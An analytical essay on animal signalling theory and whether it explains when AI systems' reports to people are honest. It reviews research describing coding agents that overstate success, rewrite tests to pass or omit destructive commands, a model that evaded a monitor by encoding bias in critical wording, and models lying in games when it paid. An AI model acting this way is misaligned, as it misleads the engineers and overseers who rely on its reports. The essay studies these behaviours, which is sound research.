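# Where biological signalling theory fails to transfer to AI reports to humans

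## How animal signals stay honest, and what an AI report is

Signalling theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that explains why animals respond to one another's calls, colours and displays, and when those signals are reliable. Economists have a related theory, developed for cases such as a job applicant showing an employer a diploma. Both theories try to explain why signals often carry true information even when the two parties want different things and one knows something the other does not. Some AI researchers have applied a definition of deception from biology to language models, because it requires no claim about what a sender intends. Whether the biologists' explanations of honesty also apply to language models is a harder question, and the answer depends partly on points that biologists still dispute.

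### Honesty as a correlation

When a Thomson's gazelle sees wild dogs coming, it often springs into the air with all four feet off the ground, a display called stotting. The gazelle is the sender and the dogs are the receivers. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) defines a signal as any behaviour or structure that functions to transmit information and to change what receivers do in a way that benefits the sender. The requirement that the sender benefit separates signals from cues. A mouse's rustling in dry grass is a cue, because it informs owls but did not evolve to do so.

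In signalling theory, a signal is honest if it correlates with some hidden state (the sender's strength, its hunger, the presence of a hawk) closely enough that receivers do better on average by heeding it than by ignoring it. A misleading signal is functional deception if its effect on the receiver benefits the sender. Neither definition requires the sender to intend anything. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, reports that Searcy and Nowicki, two leading authors in the field, prefer "reliable" because people hear "honest" as an absolute, while reliability comes in degrees that a researcher can measure.

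An honest signal can carry little information. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, measured how much parents could learn from the begging of spotless starling chicks. Chicks in wild nests begged more intensely the longer they had gone without food, but posture and calling together reduced uncertainty about this time by less than 5%. Begging reliably distinguished only the hungriest chicks from the least hungry.

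Signalling is at equilibrium when neither sender nor receiver would gain by changing strategy alone. At a fully honest equilibrium, senders in different states send different signals and receivers respond accordingly. At a pooling equilibrium, senders in different states send the same signal, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Mixtures of the two also exist, and they matter more than the pure cases.

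### What happens when lying pays

If weak gazelles could leap as well as strong ones and lost nothing by it, all of them would leap. Dogs that ignored leaping would then eat at least as well as dogs that heeded it, and once dogs ignored it, gazelles would gain nothing by leaping. The basic problem in signalling theory is that when senders benefit from lying, they lie, receivers stop listening, and the signal becomes useless even to honest senders.

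The collapse need not be complete, because ignoring a true signal can also harm the receiver. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, explains that receivers should keep fleeing even if many alarms are false, when ignoring a true alarm may be fatal and fleeing from a false one wastes a few seconds. The rate of deception that receivers should tolerate depends on how much each kind of mistake harms them.

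*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example in which a female gains 2 by mating with a high-quality male, 0 by mating with a low-quality one, and 1 by declining. Accepting a displaying male is therefore better for her on average than declining if more than half of the displaying males are of high quality. Displaying reduces the payoff of low-quality males more than that of high-quality males, and one possible outcome is a fully honest system. Another is a hybrid equilibrium, in which dishonest displays persist at a steady rate and the signal survives. High-quality males always display, low-quality males sometimes display, and females sometimes accept males that do. The payoffs imply that low-quality males must then produce half of the displays, because a female is indifferent between accepting and declining only when the split is even.

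### Five proposed answers

The simplest reason for honesty is common interest. A sender has no reason to lie if it and the receiver prefer the same response in every state of the world. Kinship creates some common interest even when relatives compete for food. A starling chick wants more food than its parents want to give it, but the extra food it gets by exaggerating is taken from siblings that share many of its genes. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues, 2025) lists this harm to present or future siblings as one of the limits on begging in the standard model. Common interest can also make other safeguards unnecessary. Számadó and Penn discuss an experiment in which birds had to fly back and forth to signal. The flights kept the signals honest when the interests of sender and receiver conflicted, but had no effect on honesty when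 they coincided.

The best-known explanation of how signals stay honest when animals' interests conflict is the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. It holds that signals are reliable because producing them burdens the signaller. The standard example is the peacock's train. On this account, only a healthy male can carry a long train, so a peahen that prefers long trains gets healthy mates. Zahavi also argued that the waste itself makes the signal reliable, because an animal proves it has resources to spare by squandering some. Many biologists were unconvinced until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he presented as a vindication of the principle. Textbooks then adopted it.

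An index is a signal that is hard to fake because it is physically or logically tied to what it indicates. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a spider that shakes its web at a rival. The heavier the spider, the more the web moves. Every spider does best to shake as hard as it can, so the movement reveals its weight. Their second example, the red deer's roar, fits the definition less well. The roar's depth depends on the length of the stag's neck, which correlates with body size, which in turn correlates with fighting ability. A stag could in principle grow a long neck without being bigger or a better fighter, but it would probably lose more in other ways than it gained from the bluff. If so, the roar is honest mainly because bluffing would leave the stag worse off, rather than because bluffing is physically impossible.

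Receivers can also deter lying by punishing it, as paper wasps do when they attack nestmates or rivals whose facial markings overstate their fighting ability. Punishment does not require a good memory or a concern for truth. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models agents that remember nothing about one another and retaliate against whoever has just deceived them. In the model, signalling becomes reliable if the punishment is severe enough, but some deception persists when it is milder.

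The last answer is reputation, which leads receivers to discount senders they have reason to distrust. Siberian jays have a particular call for a perched hawk. Intruding neighbours also give the call when there is no hawk, which gives them access to food on another group's territory. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded hawk calls to breeding jays at a feeder. The birds fled a former group member's call after 0.3 seconds on average and stayed away for more than seven minutes, but they took 9 seconds to flee a stranger's call and came back after three minutes. Neighbours' calls had no more effect than strangers'. The suspicion is reasonable, since false alarms occur about every five days and a jay meets a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months.

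"Reputation" doesn't fully describe what the jays did, because they discounted strangers that had never lied to them. A bird that kept a personal record of true and false calls would have believed a stranger until it had cause not to. The breeders seem to have relied on whether they had once lived with the caller, and so on past common interest, though the comparison between former companions and strangers rests on twelve birds. Mechanisms that are listed separately, such as reputation and common interest, often overlap in the field.

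### A gazelle with numbers

A small calculation shows what is wrong with the handicap principle as Zahavi stated it. Suppose a gazelle gains 10 if the dogs leave it alone, and the dogs leave leaping gazelles alone. A strong gazelle loses 2 by leaping and a weak one loses 14, because the weak one has less time and energy to spare if it must run after all. The strong gazelle therefore nets 8 by leaping, while the weak one would net −4 and so stays on the ground. The dogs can then rely on the leap as a sign of strength, and no animal gains by acting differently.

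If the strong animal instead loses nothing by leaping, it nets 10 and still leaps. The weak animal's net result from leaping is unchanged, so it still doesn't leap. The signal is exactly as honest as before, even though no animal that sends it loses anything by doing so. The table adds three more cases, all of which assume that the dogs leave leapers alone.

| Cost to the strong | Cost to the weak | Net gain, strong | Net gain, weak | Which animals leap |
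|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 8 | −4 | Only the strong |
| 0 | 14 | 10 | −4 | Only the strong |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Both |
| 14 | 14 | −4 | −4 | Neither |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | Both |

A signal is honest only if its benefit is greater than the cost to strong senders and less than the cost to weak ones. The cost to honest senders doesn't otherwise matter. In the third and fourth rows, the signal is costly but carries no information because the cost is the same for everyone. In the last row, the cost is higher for the weak than for the strong, but the weak still gain by signalling because their cost of 7 is less than the benefit of 10. Honesty depends on the cost of cheating, meaning what a sender would lose by sending a false signal, even though nobody incurs that cost at an honest equilibrium.

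Senders can also differ in what they gain from a signal rather than in what they give up to make it. Suppose any chick loses 4 by begging, and a meal is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 3 to a full one. The hungry chick gains 6 overall and the full one loses 1, so only the hungry one begs. Differences in benefit can also work against honesty. A strong gazelle would probably outrun the dogs anyway, so a weak one has more to gain from a successful bluff. If the bluff is worth 20 to the weak gazelle, a loss of 14 no longer deters it. Predicting whether a signal will be honest therefore requires knowing both the gain and the loss for each kind of sender. A differential trade-off is a difference in what senders give up or gain that makes faking unprofitable.

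The figures are invented, but field observations support the pattern. Gazelles that wild dogs chose to chase had stotted at lower rates than those the dogs passed over, and gazelles that escaped had stotted for longer than those that died. Gazelles also stotted less in the dry season, when they were probably in poor condition.

### The dispute over handicaps

The result in the second row of the table holds far beyond two kinds of gazelle. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved it for games in which quality varies continuously and a receiver decides how much of some resource to hand over. Let *z* be the amount that the sender obtains, *B*(*z*) its benefit, and *ẑ* the amount that it is best for the receiver to give to a sender of that quality. Left to itself the sender would ask for more than *ẑ*. Honesty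 needs a second function, *T*, that moves the sender's own best point to *ẑ*. Where benefits and costs add up, that function has the form

*T*(*z*) = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)·(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)·(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

with *ε* greater than zero. Adding *B* and *T* near *ẑ* makes the slopes cancel and leaves *B*(*ẑ*) + *D* − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)². The sender's fitness now peaks at *ẑ*, and asking for a little more or a little less lowers it. *D* is what honest senders pay or receive at equilibrium. It shifts the whole curve up or down and has no influence on where the peak lies, so it can be a cost, zero or a bonus. In the gazelle example *D* is the strong animal's 2, or its 0.

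Grafen's model seemed to confirm the handicap principle because the particular formula he chose makes every male that displays lose some survival. In his worked example, a male's fitness is *p*ʳ*q*ᵃ, where *a* is the strength of the display, *p* is what females give in response, *r* is a constant, and *q*, a number between 0 and 1, is the male's quality. A male's survival is *q*ᵃ, so each extra unit of display halves the survival of a male of quality 0.5, while a male of quality 0.7 keeps 70% of his. This differential trade-off keeps the display honest. Chisausky and colleagues note that a different formula would allow honest signals that don't reduce survival, without any change to the logic.

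Field evidence also gives the handicap principle little support. Penn and Számadó (2020), in *The Handicap Principle*, reviewed how the idea became accepted and concluded that biologists should drop it. Peacocks move about perfectly well with their trains. In the 2025 starling study, Parejo-Pulido and colleagues took 58 chicks from 29 nests, gave each pair the same food for two days, and made one chick in each pair beg for much longer than the other. Much of the begging literature relied on the idea that begging takes a physical toll, but none of 14 physiological markers, from body mass to immune function, showed a significant effect. The experiment was short and could not detect harm to siblings or attention from predators, so exaggerated begging may still do some harm.

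### Signalling trade-off theory and its test

Számadó and colleagues propose replacing the handicap principle with what they call signalling trade-off theory. They point out that a cost is a single quantity, whereas a trade-off relates two quantities, where an animal can have more of one only by having less of the other. They argue that honest signalling under a conflict of interest requires senders in different conditions to face different trade-offs. For example, a strong gazelle gives up less safety than a weak one to make the same leap.

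The theory also covers lying. Where the trade-off is the same for everyone, anyone can send the signal. For example, an edible butterfly can wear the wing pattern of a toxic species if it gives up no more for the pattern than the toxic species does. Removing a trade-off should also make lying possible. An animal about to die has no future to protect, and *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) cites the case of food-deprived male sticklebacks, which show brighter courtship colours. Under this theory, the other mechanisms are special cases of trade-offs. An animal punished for cheating trades safety for whatever it gains by lying. As for indices, Számadó and colleagues observe that it is difficult or impossible to tell whether a stag cannot fake its roar or would merely lose by faking it.

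In the most direct test, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play a signalling game for money. In each round, a computer made each player a high-quality sender, a low-quality sender or a receiver. The sender chose one of two neutral symbols. The receiver saw the symbol, but not the sender's quality, and either gave the sender a resource or kept it. Both types of sender earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource. The receiver earned 1,200 for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

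The team then varied two things separately. The first was whether a high-quality sender paid 100 forints to use the "high" symbol, paid nothing, or received a 100-forint bonus. The second was how much more the high symbol cost than the low one. The difference was either zero for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and only 200 for high-quality ones. Combining these conditions gave nine treatments of 20 rounds each. The treatments with this last arrangement reproduce the case of the honest gazelles, since a prize of 1,200 is worth paying an extra 200 for, but not an extra 1,500. Honesty should have depended on the first variable if the handicap principle were right, and on the second if the trade-off account were right.

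| What varied | Treatments | Share of honest signals |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid by high-quality senders | Bonus / free / costly | 59% / 57% / 60% |
| Extra price of the high symbol | None / same for all / differential | 49% / 56% / 71% |

The trade-off had a large effect, but the price that honest senders paid had no statistically significant effect. Receivers beat chance only under the differential trade-off, and only slightly, deciding correctly 58% of the time. No treatment came near full honesty. In the last rounds of the differential treatments, more than 90% of low-quality senders used the low symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the high one.

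This is good evidence against the claim that cost alone makes signals honest. It is weaker evidence against the view that signals must cost cheats more than honest senders, because that view also predicts honesty in the differential treatments. The players also rotated through all the roles, so each had some reason to want a code that worked. This may explain the traces of honesty in treatments where the payoffs did not support it.

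Számadó, Penn and their co-authors reject the handicap principle entirely, but the field has not settled on that view. Chisausky and colleagues agree that honest signals need not be costly, and that the principle therefore fails as a universal rule, but they deny that the handicap hypothesis is logically invalid. They take it to mean that signals cost more for the senders whom receivers should reject. On that reading, costly and cost-free honest signals come from the same mechanism, with differently shaped cost curves. Honest senders bear almost no cost if the curve rises steeply at the point where the signal would become false, whereas all senders bear a cost if it rises gradually.

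Fromhage and Henshaw would keep the idea of costly signals but drop the word "handicap". In their model, a male's fitness is his mating success multiplied by his survival. A male with more resources usually does best to increase both, so females can infer his resources from the one they can see. But *Maynard Smith revisited*, a 2025 modelling paper, still treats the handicap principle as established by theory and experiment, and *Do I Sound Sick?*, a 2025 study of infected frogs, works within the costly-signalling framework.

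Much of this dispute is about labels, and the critics share the view that matters for AI, which is that when interests conflict, one should look for what a cheat would lose. But trade-off theory has a prediction that is hard to refute, which is a weakness. Számadó and colleagues predict a differential trade-off in every honest communication system and allow that it may be far from obvious. Explaining a particular case therefore requires identifying and measuring the trade-off, as does any claim that a trade-off keeps an AI system honest.

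### How a language model comes to make reports

A language model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for each fragment that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing. The program predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the parameters to make that fragment slightly more probable after the same text. After trillions of such steps, the program can plausibly continue almost any text. Its output reflects what people write, including true statements, mistakes and lies. At this stage, training does not score the program on how readers respond to its output.

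The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, or long series of actions such as editing files and running commands, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model that estimates which answers people would prefer. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely, whatever the grader's reasons for the scores. The developer then releases the model and runs many copies of it at once, all with the same parameters.

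An AI report is a statement an AI system makes to a person about the world, its work or itself, which the person may act on. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent (a language model with access to files and programs) to fix a fault in a company's software. The agent later tells her that the work is finished and the tests pass. She can put the new code into service or spend the afternoon checking it. The agent is the sender, the engineer is the receiver, and the hidden state is whether the software now works.

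The report can mislead the engineer in several ways. The agent may never have run the tests, or it may have run them and seen some fail. It may also have rewritten the tests until they passed, in which case the report is true about the tests but the engineer draws a false conclusion from it. Even if some reports that the tests pass are false, such reports are honest signals in the biologist's sense, like the starlings' begging, if they accompany working software often enough that she does better by heeding them.

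Equivalents of the gazelle's numbers are harder to find for an agent's report. Writing "the tests pass" takes the same few words whether the tests pass or fail, so the report looks like what economists call cheap talk. If anything corresponds to the weak gazelle's 14, it must come from something other than producing the signal. Four differences between the agent and the gazelle bear on where it might come from.

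1. Training takes the place of natural selection. Stotting spread because gazelles that stotted left more offspring. The agent's way of reporting spread because a grader scored it well, and the grader and the engineer may want different things.

2. The senders are copies. Each gazelle leaps on its own account. Thousands of instances of one model may be reporting to thousands of engineers at the same moment, and a single developer can change all of them. The "strong" and "weak" senders are then the same model on good and bad days, which is closer to a hungry and a full chick than to two different gazelles.

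3. The receivers are people. A wild dog can chase or not chase. The engineer can rerun the tests, read the agent's log, ask a colleague or cancel the subscription, and she has employers, auditors and courts behind her.

4. The costs are not fitness. A gazelle that bluffs and fails may die without offspring. A coding agent has no offspring to lose, and it is unclear whether a lower reward, a correction in the next round of training or a withdrawal from service is a cost to the sender in the sense that the theory needs.

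## The case that signalling theory applies to AI

None of these differences rules out signalling theory from the start. The theory requires a sender, a receiver, a signal and some measure of what benefits the sender. The coding agent's report to the engineer provides the first three, and the agent's reward in training is one possible measure of benefit.

The theory also works outside biology. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes a game in which a sender sees how a coin lands and sends one of two initially meaningless messages, and a receiver then guesses heads or tails. Both gain if the guess is right. If players start at random, and each generation copies the last generation's strategies in proportion to how well they did, one code usually becomes dominant. Reasoning could produce the same result but isn't required. Economists use the same mathematics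 to study which companies survive in a market. The paper is mainly about how AI companies signal good conduct, but it lists AI systems among the possible senders.

Leaving intention out of the definition is especially useful for AI. To lie, in the traditional sense, is to say something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it, and whether language models have beliefs or intentions is disputed. Biologists face the same problem with fireflies and monkeys. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) treat it as largely irrelevant. They argue that a false alarm should affect the caller and the listener in the same way whether or not the caller can form an intention. Likewise, an engineer who releases broken software because an agent misled her is no better off if the agent had no intentions. In *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential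 Solutions*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) think there are good arguments that current systems have beliefs and goals, but their definition of deception does not strictly require a goal of producing false beliefs.

### From alarm calls to AI reports

Searcy and Nowicki built their definition of deception on an earlier one by the psychologist Robert Mitchell. For Mitchell, deception occurs when a receiver registers something (Y) from a signaller and responds in a way that is appropriate if Y means X, but X is not true. For example, a monkey gives an alarm call (Y) and its neighbours flee, as they should if a predator is near (X), but there is no predator.

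Mitchell pointed out that a monkey that mistakes a branch for a snake also fits this definition, though few people would call that monkey deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki therefore added that the receiver's response must benefit the signaller, so a false signal that does not benefit its sender is an error. Mitchell had been uneasy about "benefit", which can mean no more than what a human observer thinks is good for an animal. Searcy and Nowicki answered that the word has a plain meaning in evolutionary biology, where an action benefits an animal if it increases the representation of the animal's genes in later generations.

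Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) adopted this definition almost word for word in *Alignment of Language Agents*, with an AI system as the signaller and a human as the receiver. They changed the wording only to let Y include withholding a signal.

Searcy and Nowicki deliberately left silence out of their account of deception. Rivals in a fight and males courting females do not expect cooperation from one another, so an animal that keeps quiet in these situations misleads no one. Searcy and Nowicki doubted that silence was deceptive even among animals that call when they find food. If an animal calls only when it finds more than it can eat, its calls reliably indicate large finds, and it breaks no convention by eating a small one quietly. Kenton and colleagues reply that people do want cooperation from an AI system, so they count its misleading silence as deception.

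An engineer who reads a report with no mention of deleted files will assume that the agent deleted none, but only because she expects agents to report deletions. Whether silence misleads depends on what the receiver expects to hear, and someone has to establish that expectation. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs and counts the runs in which an agent executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

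Kenton and colleagues keep the benefit clause because developers might prevent falsehoods that benefit an AI system by changing what benefits it. Errors in general have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all. They also think the clause is easier to apply to AI than to animals. Biologists must infer effects on fitness, which are hard to measure, whereas a developer writes the training objective and can check the system's score. The definition has no clause about harm to the receiver, so white lies count as deceptive. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they would rather people knew when an AI statement was untrue, even if the statement did them good.

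### Putting the sender's belief back

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal definition, also traced to animal signalling theory. A signaller emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief on receiving it and acts. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions, which concern the signaller's gain, the receiver's response and the mismatch in belief. The table lists these conditions beside the older clauses.

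| Element | Searcy and Nowicki | Kenton and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Something the receiver registers | The same, or the withholding of a signal | A signal emitted at a given time; the discussion also covers strategic silence |
| Response | Appropriate if Y means X | The same | Rational, given the receiver's belief |
| Benefit | Higher fitness | Higher reward, or success at a goal the model has learned | An actual or potential gain, direct or indirect, soon or later |
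| Mismatch | X is not the case | The same | The receiver's belief differs from the signaller's belief |

The response condition changes little, since people have beliefs and usually act on them. The benefit condition is much wider, because almost any false statement that pleases a user could lead to some indirect gain later. The largest change, in the last row, is that the receiver's belief no longer has to be false, only different from the sender's. The survey does not apply this new condition consistently, since other passages still describe deception as causing false beliefs.

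The change is reasonable because people would ordinarily call someone a liar for saying something they believe is false, even if it happens to be true. But to apply the condition, a researcher has to know what the AI system believes, which is the kind of question a functional definition was supposed to avoid. Chen and colleagues are right that they attribute no intention to the model, but their definition does attribute a belief to it.

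They also propose three observable signs that separate deception from hallucination, meaning fabricated content that serves no strategy. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments can show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. A researcher can look for all three signs without knowing what the model believes, so the signs are closer to the biologists' approach than the formal definition is.

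### Different verdicts on the coding agent

Suppose the agent tells the engineer it has fixed the fault, she accepts the work, and her acceptance earns the agent a reward. If the agent saw a test fail and the software is still broken, the report is deceptive under both AI definitions.

The two definitions of deception disagree when the software passed every test but the tests missed a fault. The engineer falsely believes that the software works, and the agent benefits from her belief, so the agent's report meets every clause of Kenton and colleagues' definition. The report is not deceptive on Chen and colleagues' definition, because nothing suggests that the agent believed anything different. The benefit clause was meant to separate deception from error, but it excludes only errors that don't benefit the signaller. Searcy and Nowicki's original definition has the same gap. It would count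 a monkey as deceptive if it mistakes a branch for a snake, gives an alarm call and then finds itself alone with the food.

The verdicts reverse if the agent misreads a passing test as a failure but reports success anyway, and the software does work. Kenton and colleagues would not count this as deception, because the engineer's belief that the software works is true, but Chen and colleagues would, because her belief differs from the agent's.

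Developers who want to prevent damage should care most about false reports that humans accept, whatever the agent believed. If they also want to know whether they can trust the agent next time, they should also care about reports that the agent believed were false but that happened to be true.

Evidence from real agents is hard to classify under either definition. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases in which an agent admitted that a claim was inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged it. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims. In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but its code discarded every instruction meant to create the tables. We would expect a bias towards good news if overstating success brings some benefit, since random mistakes should also produce false reports of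 failure. But users probably have more reason to challenge a false claim of success, so selecting cases this way could produce some of the same bias.

*Truthgate* (2026) reports a small experiment that avoids this problem. A small open model worked on programming tasks whose tests could not all pass, while a separate log recorded what it did. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs. With one prompt, which forbade editing the tests but did not ask for failures to be reported, it submitted the work as "done" in 4 of 12 runs while admitting the failure in its written report. An engineer who read the report would not be misled, but a program that released any code marked "done" would be. The same output can therefore be deceptive towards one receiver and honest towards another. *Truthgate*'s pilot used toy tasks and a single model, but *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors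 and Releases* reports similar results for larger systems. It tested 14 configurations in 12 runs each, and most had no run in which the model took a shortcut and then reported the job as done.

### Mitchell's levels

A functional definition of deception covers both a stick insect's camouflage and a planned fraud. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) separate such cases using three levels of deception, adapted from the four that Mitchell distinguished in animals.

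Passive deception is built in, and the deceiver, such as a stick insect, cannot stop it. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but needs only a reflex or habit. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, whether or not it needs to relieve itself. In complex deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect it expects to have on another's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing.

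Mitchell's scale had separate levels for innate and learnt responses, but Smith and colleagues drop this distinction. It makes sense for an animal, which inherits some behaviour and acquires the rest during its life. In a language model, one could call all behaviour reflexive or all of it learnt, and they see no obvious point in training that would correspond to birth.

Smith and colleagues keep the distinction between conditioned deception, which is habitual, and complex deception, which is planned. They suggest telling the two apart by changing what the receiver knows. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, habit is the more likely explanation. The same test is harder to run on a model. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, using rewards that favoured applicants of certain nationalities. A monitoring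 program penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which conveyed the bias without triggering the penalty. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

Someone defending the use of signalling theory doesn't need to know whether the system wrote misleading summaries out of habit or by reasoning about the monitor. The summaries misled the monitor and earned reward either way, and biologists study deception in both fireflies and chimpanzees. The difference does matter for what a developer should do, because ordinary testing can reveal a habit, but a system that reasons about its testers might behave well until the test is over. That possibility also makes deception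 detectors hard to evaluate.

### Do models lie more when lying pays?

If signalling theory applies to language models, they should send false signals more often when doing so benefits them. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested this on 18 models using cheap-talk games, in which messages are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs.

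In the main game, Matching Pennies, the model secretly chose A or B and then wrote a message to another player, who would choose next. The model earned 20 points if the choices matched, and the other player earned 20 if they differed. A model that had chosen A therefore gained if the other player believed it had chosen B. Taylor and Bergen prompted the model to earn as many points as possible for itself, without mentioning deception. They counted a message as a misrepresentation if it named the option the model had not chosen. They ran each condition 144 times per model and then changed one feature of the game at a time.

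| Change from the main game | Why misrepresentation should fall | Models that misrepresented significantly less |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | There is nothing to gain | 11 of 18 |
| Both players do best by cooperating (a "Stag Hunt") | Their interests largely coincide | 4 of 18 |
| The other player has already chosen | The message cannot affect the choice | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | The model may follow the reminder | 8 of 18 |

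The order-of-play result is the most informative, because the payoffs stayed the same and only whether a lie could work changed. The evidence on payoffs is weaker. Taylor and Bergen found that the effect remained in only four models after correcting for multiple comparisons. Models that did better on reasoning tests tended to respond more to the difference between the main game and the zero-payoff game, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.57 on two tests.

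The highest rate of misrepresentation in Matching Pennies was about 50%, which is what the theory predicts for players with completely opposed interests. A model that told the truth 80% of the time would lose 80% of its games to an opponent who believed it, and one that lied 80% of the time would lose just as often to an opponent who assumed the reverse. An opponent can learn nothing from the messages only if the model lies half the time. Taylor and Bergen note the match, but say that they would need much stronger evidence to conclude that the models had reached this rate by reasoning.

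The Stag Hunt fits the theory less well. Common interest should make honesty easy, yet most models did not misrepresent significantly less there than in the other game. A model that rarely lied in either game, however, would show no difference. In total, models announced the cooperative option but took the safe one in 244 trials, and did the opposite in 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves, but also that they may have mishandled the numbers in the payoff table.

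Most of the models Taylor and Bergen tested are old by current standards, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that frontier models also readily break public promises when doing so benefits them. A more basic limit is that Taylor and Bergen studied only senders. Each game lasted one round, so no receiver could learn that the model's messages were worthless. The experiment can show that models respond to the benefits of lying, but not that receivers' distrust would make models more honest.

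Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a different objection to functional definitions in general. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and deny it, which looks like deception, although the program never chose the denial because it was useful. To rule this out, Shkolnikov would compare falsehoods that benefit the program with falsehoods that don't. For the coding agent, that means checking whether it reports success after a failure more often than it reports failure after a success. Taylor and Bergen's experiment makes a similar comparison. A program that lied at random would not lie less often when the other player had already chosen.

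Shkolnikov also argues that a goal supplied by a prompt does not belong to the model, just as a person who reads out a misleading script did not devise the deception. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the games as evidence that models want to deceive people, but it is a weaker objection to using signalling theory. The theory applies to predatory fireflies that imitate the flashes of another species and eat the males that respond, even though the fireflies did not choose their strategy or their appetite.

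### What benefits a model?

The benefit was easy to identify in the games because the prompt defined it, which is seldom true of reports to people at work. Suppose the coding agent wrongly says it has fixed a fault because graders favoured confident reports in training. The engineer releases the software, it fails the next day, and her company cancels its subscription.

If benefit means reward, this kind of report earned reward in training, so it looks deceptive. If benefit means carrying out the instructions, the agent gained nothing, because the user had asked for a working program. If it means the developer's profit, the report did harm. If it means success at some goal the model acquired in training, we can't tell whether the report helped without knowing the goal. The same false statement can therefore be either deception or error, depending on what "benefit" means, which the definitions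 don't specify.

Developers can measure reward, which is the advantage Kenton and colleagues claim for it. But they measure it during training, when the grader is the receiver whose response matters. The engineer's response after release affects no score unless the developer collects it and trains on it. Strictly, then, her acceptance of the report does not benefit the agent, and we can say at most that a grader would have rewarded the same report.

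Kenton and colleagues' alternative, a learned goal, avoids this difficulty, but researchers would have to infer the goal rather than measure it, using the model's behaviour in situations unlike its training. Smith and colleagues explain why this is harder than with animals. Biologists can safely assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then work out from its actions what it believes. With a language model, researchers may know neither what it wants nor what it believes. Their reasoning could also become circular if they inferred from a false report that the model wants approval, and then called the report deceptive because it won approval.

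Chen and colleagues include continued use and positive evaluations among the possible benefits to a model. Continued use certainly benefits the company that sells the model. But if the company's benefit is the one that counts, it makes more sense to treat the company as the sender. The economics of sellers and buyers would then apply directly, without an analogy to animals.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception: A Functional Account*, would remove benefit from the definition of deception. People sometimes tell lies that harm themselves and help others, and these are still lies. Artiga and Paternotte admit that they know of no real case of this in other animals and rely on imagined ones. They instead require that a deceptive trait have the function of misinforming, where a trait's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is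 their function and the sound they make is a by-product. Intentions can also give something a function, as they do for a screwdriver.

The proposal gives two answers for the coding agent. The developer built it to give accurate reports, so by design the function of its reports is to inform. But if graders repeatedly gave false reports high scores because the graders believed them, then false reports exist because they mislead. Someone with the training records could in principle find out whether this happened. The proposal replaces the unclear question of what is good for a model with the factual question of how its behaviour arose.

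That history matters even more for explaining honesty than for the definitions. We can apply a definition of deception to a single false report, with one sender and one receiver, but explaining why signals stay honest requires benefits that change what senders do later and losses that change which signals receivers heed. In *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, Searcy and Nowicki (2019) expect signals to be reliable on average at evolutionary equilibrium, after selection has acted on both senders and receivers. Their argument that intentions are irrelevant also relies on selection, which responds to benefits and losses whatever the animal intends.

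So anything that counts as the agent's benefit must also shape its later reports. Reward does this during training. The developer's profit does so only if people at the company trace a lost customer to a false report and retrain the model. The engineer's annoyance does so only if those people learn of it.

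## Two opposed cases that it does not apply

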